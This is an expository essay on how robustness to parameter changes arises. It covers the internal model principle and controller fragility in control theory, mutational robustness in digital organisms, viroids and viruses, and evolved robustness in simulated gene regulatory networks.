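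Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes the same choice in classical engineering. Feeding back the error alone can reduce sensitivity to parameters, but this requires high gain. Adding the right internal structure brings the final error to exactly zero with only moderate gain.

High gain can make the circuit unstable if its sensor is slow. Suppose the controller reads y through a sensor whose reading x follows dx/dt = y − x, and acts on r − x. The steady state is unchanged, but with g = 1 and m = 0.1, the circuit is stable only if k is below 2.42. With a larger k, such as the gain of 10 in the table, its oscillations grow. At k = 2.4 and d = 5, the output settles at 1.16, so the error is still 16%. A system that needs more precision than this would benefit from a smaller leak. How far evolution or training goes towards an integrator should therefore depend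 on how much harm the remaining error does and how slow the system's parts are, which the necessity theorems don't address.

### Which parameters have to vary

The RPA theorems are special cases of an older result, the internal model principle. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that if a linear system stays stable and keeps regulating its output under small parameter changes "of specified types", it must have feedback of the regulated quantity and, inside the feedback loop, a model of how outside signals behave over time. For a constant disturbance, the model is an integrator, which holds its value when the error is zero. For a sine wave of known frequency, it is an oscillator of that frequency.

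Wonham's 2018 note proves a version for plain sets and functions, which makes it easier to see why the model is needed. Wonham divides the system into the outside world, the plant (the thing controlled) and the controller. If regulation is perfect, the error is always zero, so a controller driven only by the error receives nothing, and its next state depends only on its present one. Yet the outside signal may keep changing, and the controller's states have to keep in step with it. If those states also carry enough information to distinguish the world's states, the controller's sequence of states is a faithful copy of the world's.

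This argument assumes that the controller works from the error. To derive that from robustness, Wonham needs an assumption he calls Rich Parameter Perturbation. For each state of the outside world, changes in the parameters of the world and the plant must be able to take both through all their states. The controller's next state must stay the same throughout these changes, so it can depend only on the controller's present state, which is the feedback property assumed above. The controller's own parameters don't have to vary in a comparable way.

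In the two-variable circuit, changes in d alone are enough to rule out the leak. Changes in g, which belongs to the plant, rule out feedforward even if the engineer gets c exactly right. Suppose the engineer designed u = r − d for g = 1, and g then rises to 1.1. The output falls about 9% below r and, as in Ma and colleagues' feedforward circuits, nothing corrects it. An integrator would correct this error. But changes in m or r, which belong to the controller, defeat the integrator too, because a controller can't use its set point to detect that the set point has moved.

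So the theorem's perturbations are mostly changes in what the controller acts on. Mutation can also change the controller itself, as can noise in all the weights of a neural network. Hirono and colleagues note that biochemical systems have no given boundary between controller and controlled system. One could treat one part as the controlled system and the rest as the controller, but then some of the perturbations fall on the controller, where the principle does not guarantee that exact regulation can survive.

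### Controllers that are fragile to their own coefficients

A controller can be robust to changes in the system it controls (the plant) and still be extremely sensitive to changes in its own coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined controllers designed with several standard methods for optimal and robust control. In their examples, vanishingly small changes in the coefficients made the whole system unstable.

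The slow-sensor circuit suggests how this can happen. A designer who minimised only the steady error would push k as close as possible to 2.42. The circuit is stable at k = 2.4, but a 1% rise, to 2.424, makes it unstable. A designer who expected k to be off by as much as 20% would choose about 2.0. The output at d = 5 would then settle at 1.19 instead of 1.16, which is three percentage points less accurate, but the circuit would stay stable even if k rose by 20%.

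Other control theorists thought Keel and Bhattacharyya had overstated their case. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that designers could easily fix the problem by changing what they optimise. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, showed that the measure behind the original claim can be very conservative, making controllers look more fragile than they are.

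These objections limit how common the problem is, but one kind of robustness still doesn't imply the other. Even under Makila's remedy, a designer who wants a controller to tolerate errors in its own coefficients has to include that tolerance in the criterion. Training with weight noise adds such a criterion, but the margin it favours, like the choice of k = 2.0, requires no new component.

### Problems with no exact solution

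For nonlinear systems, exact regulation may be impossible under a wide enough class of perturbations. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021) prove this in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, using a very simple plant that receives a sine wave the controller has to cancel.

They allow small distortions of the plant, which can be any continuous function. Such a distortion can add N further harmonics and a constant to the sine wave, each with its own small strength, so describing the result takes 2N + 1 numbers. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no information and has to generate the whole cancelling wave from its internal state. A smooth controller with a fixed number of internal variables can't generate a family of waves that takes more independent numbers to describe than the controller has variables. Since N can be arbitrarily large, some small distortion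 will always produce a wave that the controller can't cancel.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about robust perfect adaptation, because those concern constant disturbances. The controller then has to hold only one steady value for each control signal, no matter how a small distortion changes the plant, and an integrator can hold any value. In their survey of known results, Bin and colleagues list constant signals as a case where exact regulation survives small nonlinear changes, given a suitable stability condition. The proof also doesn't cover controllers that switch abruptly or have infinitely many internal variables, but implementing these in practice may require approximations that make the regulation inexact.

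Bin and colleagues conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for uncertain nonlinear systems. Smooth controllers with a fixed number of variables can achieve it robustly in many cases where they cannot achieve exact regulation. In those cases, there is no point asking what structure exact robustness requires, because no controller of this kind has it.

### What counts as an internal model

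Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the principle does not prove that a successful agent must have a model of its world, although it attracts people outside control theory because it seems to prove this. He argues that the principle defines "internal model" far too broadly, so that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. In his view, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

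Wonham's abstract definitions seem open to this objection. For example, a lamp might circle a post at a steady speed, with the post's shadow as the "controller". Each position of the lamp gives a different position of the shadow, and the shadow's present position determines its next one. Wherever the lamp starts, the shadow follows its motion immediately. The shadow therefore meets the conditions of the version that assumes error feedback, although it regulates nothing and nobody uses it. The linear theorem is stricter. Francis and Wonham place the model inside the feedback loop, where it acts on the plant, so a shadow that acts on nothing would not qualify.

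Even there, the model can represent very little. A bacterium's methylation level counts as a model of a constant attractant concentration because both stay constant when nothing disturbs them. This is a real and useful constraint on the circuit, but the methylation level models only the fact that the concentration stays constant. It does not predict where the food is or what will happen if the bacterium turns.

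## Digital organisms and viruses: when mutation favours robustness

The control theorems assume a system that already survives changes in its parameters and show what it must contain. For evolution, we must first explain why organisms would come to tolerate mutations at all. Tolerating mutations does not make an organism grow or reproduce faster. It makes a difference only when a mutation occurs, and then it helps the offspring rather than the parent.

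The usual explanation for why mutation favours robustness is that robust parents leave more viable offspring. Suppose two parents each have ten offspring, half of which carry one new mutation. If one in five of these mutations is lethal in the first family and four in five are lethal in the second, nine offspring survive in the first and six in the second. When offspring inherit their parents' tolerance of mutations, the first family's size relative to the second's grows by half every generation.

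This advantage depends on mutations being common. If only one offspring in a thousand carried a mutation, the first family would gain just 0.06% per generation. When mutations are rare, the advantage can't be much larger than the mutation rate, so almost any other difference between the families would outweigh it. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche reduces its genetic and environmental robustness* describes the origin of robustness as an unsolved question and states that a mutation that increases robustness will hardly become more common, because it only buffers other mutations.

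### Where a population settles on a neutral set

A neutral set consists of genotypes of equal fitness linked by single mutations. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, calculated how a large population distributes itself over such a set. In their model, genotypes outside the set are so unfit that their descendants hardly matter. Each offspring mutates with probability μ, at one random position. A genotype with L positions and A possible symbols at each has L(A − 1) single mutations. If d of these lead to other members of the set, the chance that an offspring stays in the set is

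1 − μ·(1 − d/(L(A − 1)))

The number d is the genotype's number of neutral neighbours, and it measures mutational robustness here.

The smallest interesting set has three genotypes in a line, 1–2–3. The middle one has two neutral neighbours and each end has one, so if the three are equally common, the average is 4/3, or about 1.33. But they don't stay equally common. Genotype 2 receives mutants from both ends, while each end receives them only from genotype 2, so the middle grows at first. It stops growing once so few individuals remain at the ends that they can't supply more. At equilibrium, the mutants arriving at each genotype are in proportion to its share of the population. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the shares and λ for the constant of proportion,

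λp₁ = p₂, λp₂ = p₁ + p₃, λp₃ = p₂

Multiplying the middle equation by λ and substituting the other two gives λ²p₂ = 2p₂, so λ = √2, or about 1.41. The three genotypes make up 29%, 41% and 29% of the population. Adding the three equations shows that λ equals p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃, the average number of neutral neighbours in the population. Evolution has raised this average from 1.33 to 1.41, although all three genotypes are equally fit.

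The same calculation works for any connected neutral set. The average number of neutral neighbours at equilibrium is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which genotypes are neighbours, and the matching eigenvector gives each genotype's share of the population. The mutation rate does not appear in the equations, so it affects how fast a population reaches equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself. Mutation favours the more robust genotypes, but every genotype in the set keeps some share of the population. In the line, the two end genotypes still make up 59% of it.

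Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long. Molecules that folded into a target shape replicated about 10,000 times faster than those that did not. They enumerated a neutral set of 51,028 sequences with this shape. The average sequence had 12.0 neutral neighbours out of 54 possible mutations, and the theory predicted an average of 15.7 in a large population. Simulated populations of 10,000 converged on that value whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24, the maximum in the set, so those that started at the maximum became less robust. Populations at the predicted value were 31% more robust than one spread evenly over the set, though the absolute change was modest, with the share of harmless mutations rising from 22% to 29%.

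They became less robust because a genotype's success depends on how many neutral neighbours it has, how many those neighbours have, and so on outwards. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, illustrates this with the biologist John Maynard Smith's word game. Each genotype is a four-letter string, a mutation changes one letter, and a string is functional if it is an English word. The largest connected set has 2,268 words, but at equilibrium 420 of them hold 90% of the population. SAYS and SEED both have 21 neutral neighbours, yet SAYS is 10,000 times more common. Some words with few neutral neighbours, such as WHYS, do well because they are next to the crowded core.

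This concentration also limits what a large population can evolve into. In Smerlak's simulations, WORD almost always evolved into GENE, but OPUS rarely evolved into ARTS, because the path between them is narrow and made up of fragile words. A population of 100 was more likely to get from OPUS to ARTS than a population of 1,000, which soon got stuck in the core.

### Small populations

The theory applies only to populations in which many mutants compete at the same time. In a population of M individuals, about Mμ new mutants appear in each generation. If Mμ is much smaller than 1, the population nearly always consists of copies of a single genotype, and occasionally a neutral mutant replaces all the others by chance. On the three-genotype line, such a population moves from genotype 1 to genotype 2 as readily as from 2 to 1. It therefore spends a third of its time at each genotype, and the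 long-run average stays at 1.33.

In the RNA simulations, the average stayed near 12.0 while Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 only when Mμ was about 500. If one copy in a thousand carried a mutation, an Mμ of 500 would require half a million individuals. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) reports the same dependence on population size for proteins. According to the paper, the standard neutral theory of evolution cannot explain this effect because it usually treats robustness as constant.

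Natural selection easily removes slightly harmful mutations from a large population, but in a small one, genetic drift (chance changes in how common each genotype is) can spread them through the whole population. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, asked whether small populations evolve protection against this. They used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for memory and processor time. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, then took the most common genotype from each population and tested every possible single mutation.

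| Median for the commonest genotypes | Populations of 100 | Populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations with no effect | 40% | 26% |
| Mutations that lower fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Non-lethal mutations that lower fitness by 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal mutations | 33% | 37% |
| Mean relative fitness after one mutation | 0.612 | 0.611 |

Average damage, in the last row, is the same for both groups, so neither is more robust by that measure. By the share of neutral mutations, the measure that van Nimwegen and colleagues used, the small populations are clearly more robust. LaBar and Adami then put every genotype into populations of 50 for 1,000 generations. The genotypes from small populations lost 1% of their fitness, and those from large populations lost 6%. Drift can spread mutations that are only slightly harmful, and the small populations had evolved genotypes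 in which few such mutations are possible.

LaBar and Adami stress that small populations end up with these designs because they can't keep riskier ones, not because these designs outcompete others. A small population with a design in which many mutations would be slightly harmful accumulates those mutations and loses fitness until it reaches a safer design. They also compared genotypes of equal fitness and rejected the alternative explanation that the small populations were just less well adapted and lower on the same fitness peak.

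*Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate on the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (Elena, Wilke and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier hypothesis that small populations would favour robustness for a different reason. Krakauer and Plotkin proposed in 2002 that such populations would favour mechanisms, such as redundancy, that mask harmful mutations. LaBar and Adami's programs fit this hypothesis only partly, because they had more mutations with no effect, as masking would produce, but also more with large effects. *Moderate Amounts of Epistasis are Not Evolutionarily Stable in Small Populations* (Sydykova, LaBar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the two pressures, with high mutation rates favouring flat fitness peaks and small population size favouring steep ones.

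### The trade-off between height and flatness

The competing genotypes discussed so far have nearly the same fitness. But if the mutation rate is high enough, selection can favour a more robust genotype even if it reproduces more slowly.

Take two types. Type A has fitness 1.0, and 90% of its mutations are harmful. Type B has fitness 0.8, and 50% of its mutations are harmful. Let each offspring receive U new mutations on average, and suppose that they strike independently and that the harmful ones are lethal. The chance of receiving no harmful mutation is then e^(−0.9U) for A and e^(−0.5U) for B. Multiplying by fitness gives each type's growth per generation in working offspring:

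A: 1.0 × e^(−0.9U)  B: 0.8 × e^(−0.5U)

B grows faster when 0.8 × e^(0.4U) is greater than 1, which means that U must exceed ln(1.25)/0.4, or about 0.56 mutations per generation.

| Mutations per offspring (U) | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In general, the threshold is the logarithm of the ratio of the two fitnesses, divided by the difference between the two shares of harmful mutations. It therefore rises with the handicap in fitness and falls with the advantage in robustness. Wilke and Adami (2003) describe how a single population can likewise raise its average fitness by becoming more robust, even if its individuals replicate more slowly.

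The threshold is the same if the harmful mutations only weaken their bearers, provided that the population is large and has had time to settle. In each generation, the number of type A individuals with no harmful mutations is multiplied by 1.0 × e^(−0.9U). Their share of type A stays constant only if this factor equals the type's average fitness, so the average fitness is again e^(−0.9U). A mild mutation harms each bearer less than a severe one, but it persists longer and more individuals carry it, and the two effects cancel. According to this classical result, a type benefits from having fewer harmful mutations but not from having milder ones.

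### Forty pairs of digital populations

In 2001, Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues tested the trade-off with digital organisms. They coined the phrase "survival of the flattest" to describe how a group on a low, broad fitness peak can beat a faster-replicating group on a high, narrow one when mutation rates are high.

They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors. The environments were identical, but one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common one from the high-mutation population. They then had the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster replicator won at low mutation rates and the slower one won at high rates.

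Only the mutation rate differed, so tolerance of mutation can't have been a by-product of a harsher environment. However, Wilke and his colleagues chose the 12 pairs for their large gap in replication rate, because a trade-off is easiest to see there. The result therefore shows that high mutation rates can produce slower, more robust organisms, but it gives less evidence about how often they do.

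Flat populations don't always win in simulations either. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulated populations of replicating molecules at high mutation rates. Some were "steep", with a dominant sequence that mutations easily damaged, and some were "flat", with no lasting dominant sequence. When the two kinds competed, the steep ones won quickly in all cases but one, in which the steep population was close to its error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain its sequences. The two kinds replicated at comparable rates overall, so slower replication doesn't explain why the flat ones lost. The flat populations contained many more parasites, molecules that others copy but that contribute nothing, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

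### Viroids under ultraviolet light

Viroids are plant pathogens made of a short RNA molecule that encodes no proteins. In 2006, Codoñer and colleagues compared two viroid species that can infect the same plant. The review *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes one as fast-reproducing but brittle and the other as slow-reproducing but robust, meaning that many mutations leave its folded shape unchanged. The brittle species outcompeted the robust one in ordinary plants, but the robust species had the advantage when the experimenters exposed the plants to short-wave ultraviolet light, which causes mutations in viroids.

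The result is what the trade-off predicts, but the two viroid species differ in many ways besides robustness. Radiation might harm the fast viroid more for some other reason, or change the plant in a way that suits the slow one. The measure of robustness was also indirect, based on the predicted shapes of mutant RNA rather than on how well the mutants grew. Sanjuán and colleagues, who ran the virus experiment below, call the viroid result only "compatible with" survival of the flattest. They think direct proof requires at least showing that the winner depends on the mutation rate and measuring the average effect of mutations in each competitor.

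### A virus with added mutagens

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tried to meet both conditions with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animal cells. They grew two populations for about 100 generations in the same kind of cell. Population A came from an artificial assembly of several viral strains, and population B from a natural strain that had spent a long time in the laboratory. Their sequences differed at 54 positions.

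They estimated the fitness of 1,000 individual viruses from each population. Population A contained the fittest viruses but also a long tail of very unfit ones, while B's clustered around intermediate values. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 2.05 for A and 0.23 for B. Yet B carried about twice as many mutations in the two regions they sequenced. A low mutation rate could explain B's narrow spread in fitness but not its extra mutations, whereas robustness explains both.

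Without a mutagen, A outgrew B. Sanjuán and colleagues then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes copying errors in RNA. B did steadily better against A as the dose rose, and outgrew A above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen, 5-azacytidine, also helped B relative to A. Competitions between single clones from the two populations showed the same trend, which makes it less likely that a few rare beneficial mutants caused the trend.

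Sanjuán and colleagues measured the effect of mutations by passing 24 lines of each virus through repeated bottlenecks for about 25 generations, starting each new infection from the offspring of a single virus. Selection is weak under these conditions, so harmful mutations build up. A lost much more fitness than B. From the size and spread of the losses, they estimated that the average harmful mutation lowered fitness by 44% in A but only 6% in B. The two rates of harmful mutation, 0.062 and 0.112 per generation, did not differ significantly.

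B was therefore robust because its harmful mutations were milder rather than fewer. Under the classical result, milder mutations should have given B no advantage. Sanjuán and colleagues conclude that their data contradict the classical model, which leaves out repeated mutations and mutations that reverse earlier ones.

That contradiction seems weaker than they suggest, because the classical result describes a population that has settled into balance. Their competitions lasted at most two days, or about eight generations at the rate of roughly four a day in their earlier cultures. Suppose that both viruses started without mutations, that the mutagen then gave each one harmful mutation per generation, and that within each virus every harmful mutation multiplied fitness by the same factor. After eight generations, A's average fitness would have fallen to 37% of its starting value, and B's to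 only 67%. B would need roughly another forty generations to fall nearly as far as A. Until then, mild mutations are an advantage, and the classical model can account for this without repeated or reverse mutations.

Another possible explanation is that B's copying enzyme kept the mutagen out. After three rounds of growth with 5-fluorouracil, Sanjuán and colleagues found more mutations in B than in A, 9.6 per 10,000 positions against 7.1, and they argue that a difference in exclusion can't explain the outcome. These counts don't prove that both viruses received the same number of mutations, because a robust virus survives with mutations that would eliminate a fragile one. Sanjuán and colleagues also concede that B might grow better in cells stressed by the mutagen, though they think this can't explain all their observations. The bottleneck experiment is the best evidence against both alternatives,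 because B was more tolerant in it with no mutagen present.

Selection here acted on two populations that already differed in robustness, so it didn't produce the robust one. Sanjuán and colleagues leave open whether a mutagen could turn a fragile virus into a robust one. Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005) offer better evidence on that question in *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*. They evolved φ6, a virus of bacteria, with different levels of co-infection, in which several viruses enter the same cell. Co-infecting viruses can share proteins, so a working gene in one covers for a broken gene in another, and mutations do less harm. Montville and colleagues predicted that frequent co-infection would therefore weaken selection for robustness. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness* lists this loss of robustness among the effects that experiments had established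 by 2007. Sanjuán and colleagues count the φ6 work as indirect evidence that robustness can evolve.

### Steady movement towards flatter regions

Survival of the flattest compares a low, broad fitness peak with a high, narrow one. A 2026 study by Razi Fachar Eldeen and Naama Brenner in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* considers evolutionary paths of equal fitness. According to Technion's *The Flat Side of Evolution*, populations move deterministically towards flatter regions rather than wandering among these paths at random, as one might expect. In flatter regions, mutations and other perturbations change an organism's traits less.

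The formula for noise in the weights suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a level ridge of equally fit designs is narrow at one end and broad at the other. A parent on the ridge has offspring scattered slightly to either side, and their average loss of fitness is half the variance of the scatter times the curvature across the ridge. If the variance is 0.04, offspring have an average fitness of 0.98 where the curvature is 1 and 0.92 where it is 4. In a large population, this difference moves the average position towards the broad end in every generation, without relying on chance. This effect is the continuous counterpart of van Nimwegen and colleagues' result.

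Technion says the robustness emerges without direct selection, but also calls it a survival advantage. Both descriptions fit the ridge, because parents on it are equally fit but their offspring differ in fitness. The result applies to equally fit organisms, so it doesn't imply that organisms will give up much fitness to become more robust. Whether they do still depends on the mutation rate.

Mutation need not be the only cause of such movement. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) models a population whose members face varying conditions, so a genotype's fitness fluctuates around its average. The population tends to settle on genotypes whose fitness varies least, and these lie in flat regions of the average fitness landscape. Moderate mutation rates amplify the effect. So when a population occupies a flat region, its environment may have moved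 it there as much as its mutations did. Gradient descent can produce a similar movement in neural networks.

### What makes an organism tolerant

All of these experiments measured how well organisms tolerate mutation, but they provide much less evidence about which internal design provides the tolerance. In the virus study, for example, Sanjuán and colleagues did not identify which of the differences between A and B made B robust, and they cite calculations indicating that one or a few changes can alter a protein's robustness. Such a change might only make the protein more stable, without adding a feedback loop or any other new component.

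Experimenters can test every instruction in a digital organism's program. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami followed programs as they adapted to a high mutation rate. In many cases, up to 30% of single mutations came to have no effect. At first, harmful mutations tended to do less damage together than their separate effects would suggest, but in the robust programs their effects were on average independent. Edlund and Adami interpret this change as a recoding that separates the vital sections of the genome, so that damage to one section no longer affects another.

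This resembles the modularity that Wentworth hoped to derive from broad optima, but the evidence is indirect. Two mutations can affect replication independently even if the instructions they alter aren't in separate modules, and many pairs can still interact without this showing in the average. The recoded programs also differ from an integrator in that they fail less often when an instruction changes, whereas an integrator corrects the error a change has caused. To find out whether mutation favours one design over another, we need systems where we can see every connection, such as simulated gene networks.

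## Simulated gene networks: what structure robustness brings

In a simulated gene network, a researcher can see every connection, change any of them, and compare networks that evolved with networks that did not. Many of these simulations use a model that the biologist Andreas Wagner introduced in the 1990s. It has N genes and an N × N table of numbers, in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i. A positive entry means that gene j activates gene i, a negative entry that it represses it, and zero that there is no connection. This table is the genotype. From a fixed starting pattern, the simulation updates all the genes at once:

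sᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ(t))

Here sⱼ(t) is the activity of gene j at step t, and f is a steep S-shaped function that turns positive sums into nearly +1 (on) and negative sums into nearly −1 (off). If the activities stop changing, the final pattern is the phenotype. A mutation changes an entry in the table, so it is a parameter perturbation, often a large one.

### Selection for any stable pattern

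The biologist C. H. Waddington used the word canalization for development that gives the same result despite genetic and environmental differences. The usual explanation was long selection for one best phenotype. Siegal and Bergman (2002) tested this in *Waddington's canalization revisited* by simulating populations of 500 ten-gene networks for 400 generations and varying how strongly selection favoured one pattern of gene expression. In some runs they set the strength to zero, so a network only had to settle into some stable pattern. The patterns then drifted away from the original one, but the networks still became less sensitive to mutation, about as quickly as in the runs with selection. In densely connected networks, the share of mutations that left a network able to settle rose from 73% to 95%.

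The mutations replaced the strengths of existing interactions with new random numbers and never added connections, so the networks became robust only through changes in those strengths.

Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012), in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, found that random networks in many versions of the model cycle through patterns more often than they settle into a stable one. Most evolutionary studies treat cycling networks as dead, so even reaching any stable pattern is a demanding requirement, and many mutations can make a network fail it.

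In most of Siegal and Bergman's runs, robust parents had the usual advantage of more viable offspring. In one version, Siegal and Bergman removed this advantage by letting each pair of parents produce offspring until one was stable. Robustness still evolved, possibly because each offspring received a random mixture of rows from its parents' tables. Rows that work with many other rows are more likely to end up in a stable offspring, and they probably also tolerate mutations elsewhere in the table.

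### Networks that can change their wiring

In *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner simulated gene networks whose connections could appear and disappear. A network was viable if it went from a given starting pattern to a given final pattern. Fewer than one in a hundred million random networks with 20 genes and 200 interactions were viable. In a sample of 10,000 viable networks, the most robust stayed viable after 98% of single changes and the least robust after 0.3%.

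Nearly all viable networks belong to one connected neutral set, so evolution can get from the fragile ones to the robust ones in small steps. Among networks with five genes and six or seven interactions, 37,338 out of about 63 million were viable, and a random walk that changed one interaction at a time reached every one of them without leaving the set.

Van Nimwegen's theory therefore applies, and Ciliberti and colleagues used it to estimate how much selection for viability alone would raise robustness in a large population with frequent mutation. The estimated increase over the average viable network grew with the number of genes and reached a factor of about three at 40 genes.

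They also worked out how to build a robust network. We can think of each interaction as a vote on whether a gene should be on or off. Suppose a gene has five inputs of equal strength.

| Votes for the correct state | Votes against | Sum | Sum if a correct vote disappears | Sum if a correct vote reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A sum of 1 puts the gene in the correct state, but losing one vote leaves a tie and reversing one puts the gene in the wrong state. When all five votes agree, two can reverse with no effect. The recipe makes the votes in the final pattern agree as far as possible. When genes change state during development, a vote that is correct at the end was wrong at the start. The recipe makes the influences of these genes roughly cancel out, so that the network moves quickly to its final pattern. Networks that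 reached it in fewer steps were much more robust.

This margin of votes lets a function survive parameter changes exactly without integral feedback. An adapting circuit has a continuous output, so a small change in a constant shifts the output unless something corrects it. A gene that is either on or off can stay in exactly the same state after such a change, and the robust networks have no component that detects and corrects errors. Evolution favours the margin but does not force any particular wiring, because a huge number of different wirings provide it.

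### Comparison with random networks of equal fitness

An evolved network may be robust only because any network that does its task well has to be. Kaneko and Kikuchi (2020), in *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, tested this by comparing evolved networks with randomly sampled ones of the same fitness. Their networks had 32 genes and 80 links, and fitness was the difference between one output gene's activity with an input signal on and its activity with the signal off. Only about one random network in 10¹⁶ had a fitness of at least 0.99 out of 1, so they used a method from statistical physics for sampling rare cases.

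At fitness levels up to about 0.5, evolved and sampled networks were equally robust. Above that, the evolved ones were more robust, and the gap widened as fitness rose. Kaneko and Kikuchi called a link essential if deleting it lowered fitness below 0.8. At the highest fitness, the most common number of essential links was 3 in evolved networks and 15 in sampled ones.

They then capped fitness at 0.99, so that further improvement brought no benefit, and continued the simulation for up to a million generations. The number of essential links varied widely when the populations first reached the cap. It later fell, and the most common number became 2 in some populations and 4 in others. The task never changed and the simulation had no noise in gene activity, so mutation must have favoured the more robust networks.

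The reason the evolved networks were robust was less clear. Both groups had the same number of genes that could influence the output, and the same numbers of various small wiring patterns, such as feedback loops. The evolved networks tended to have more paths from input to output. Only 0.1% of them had a single path, compared with 4% of the sampled networks. But even among networks with the same number of paths, the evolved ones had fewer essential links, so the extra paths explain only part of their robustness.

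Negative feedback loops and incoherent feedforward loops, the starting points for the two adaptation designs, were rarer in both groups than in random networks of any fitness. This is unsurprising, because the task rewarded a lasting response to the input, which an adapting circuit would have cancelled. But it shows that mutation can make networks more robust without favouring the structures in the adaptation theorems.

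### Spare copies and distributed compensation

Most single-gene deletions leave yeast cells alive. A cell might survive because it has a second copy of the gene or because the rest of the network compensates. According to Siegal and Bergman, Andreas Wagner analysed yeast genes in 2000 and concluded that interactions between unrelated genes, rather than duplicate copies, explain this robustness. He attributed these interactions to selection for a best phenotype. Siegal and Bergman object that selection for stable development alone could have produced them.

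Robustness might also come from a specialised buffer. Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, hides genetic differences between fruit flies that become visible when experimenters disable it. Bergman and Siegal (2003) argue that a network needs no such mechanism, because buffering arises from the network as a whole. They propose that removing an arbitrary gene from an evolved network could also uncover hidden variation, so variation appearing when a gene is lost is poor evidence that the gene's function was to hide it.

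Spreading a function over several parts can help or hurt, depending on what mutations do. Suppose a signal of strength 1 can travel through one link of strength 1 or four links of strength 0.25. If each link is independently off by about 10% of its own strength, the typical error in the total is 0.1 with one link and 0.05 with four. If each link is instead independently off by a fixed 0.1, the typical error is 0.1 with one link and 0.2 with four, because more links add error. If one link disappears, the single-link network loses the whole signal and the four-link network loses a quarter. A process that deletes links or changes them in proportion to their strength therefore favours spreading the signal over many links, while one that adds the same noise to every link favours using few.

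The simulations and the yeast data both suggest that distributed compensation matters more than spare copies. But Pujato, MacCarthy and colleagues (2013), in *The Underlying Molecular and Network Level Mechanisms in the Evolution of Robustness*, describe the molecular mechanisms as poorly understood.

### Robustness to mutation as a by-product

Gene activity in real cells is noisy, and this noise can produce tolerance of mutations. In *Shaping Robust System through Evolution* (2008), Kunihiko Kaneko (not the Tadamune Kaneko of the 2020 study) simulated networks of 64 genes, eight of which had to end up switched on. He added random noise to the activity of every gene and, in each generation, kept the quarter of 200 networks with the best average score over 200 noisy runs.

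When the noise strength was below about 0.04, the best networks did the task perfectly, but many of their mutants failed badly. Between about 0.04 and 0.12, even the worst networks in the population performed almost perfectly. Above 0.12, noise kept flipping the genes and no network reached full fitness. The lower threshold was sharp in large networks and more gradual in small ones.

Kaneko explains the threshold by how the networks reach their final pattern. Networks that evolved under low noise often take a roundabout route and reach the target only from starting patterns close to the usual one. A small disturbance, from noise or a changed interaction between genes, can send them to a different pattern. Under high noise they often fail, so selection removes them. The remaining networks reach the target from a wide range of starting patterns, and a mutation rarely diverts them. About half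 the genes that didn't affect fitness also became fixed in one state.

Kaneko concludes that networks become robust to mutation only when gene activity is noisy enough. That seems too strong, since Siegal and Bergman's networks and those of Kaneko and Kikuchi became more robust without any noise. However, the studies used different tests. Kaneko compared networks that evolved under different amounts of noise and looked for almost complete tolerance of single mutations, whereas the others measured improvement over unevolved or randomly sampled networks. The networks he evolved under low noise may also have been more robust than random ones of equal fitness. Still, noise made a large difference in his model. Raising the mutation rate increased the noise the networks needed to become robust, perhaps partly because each offspring then carried more damage.

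*Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA* (Ancel and Fontana, 2000) shows in physical detail how one kind of robustness can bring the other. Heat makes a folded RNA molecule switch between its most stable shape and others with slightly higher energy. Ancel and Fontana simulated populations of 1,000 molecules, each 76 letters long, and scored every shape a molecule took by its similarity to a target, weighted by the time spent in it. Selection favoured molecules that spent most of their time in one good shape. The average number of shapes within easy reach fell to between about 13 and 30, but stayed between about 126 and 254 in populations where only the most stable shape counted.

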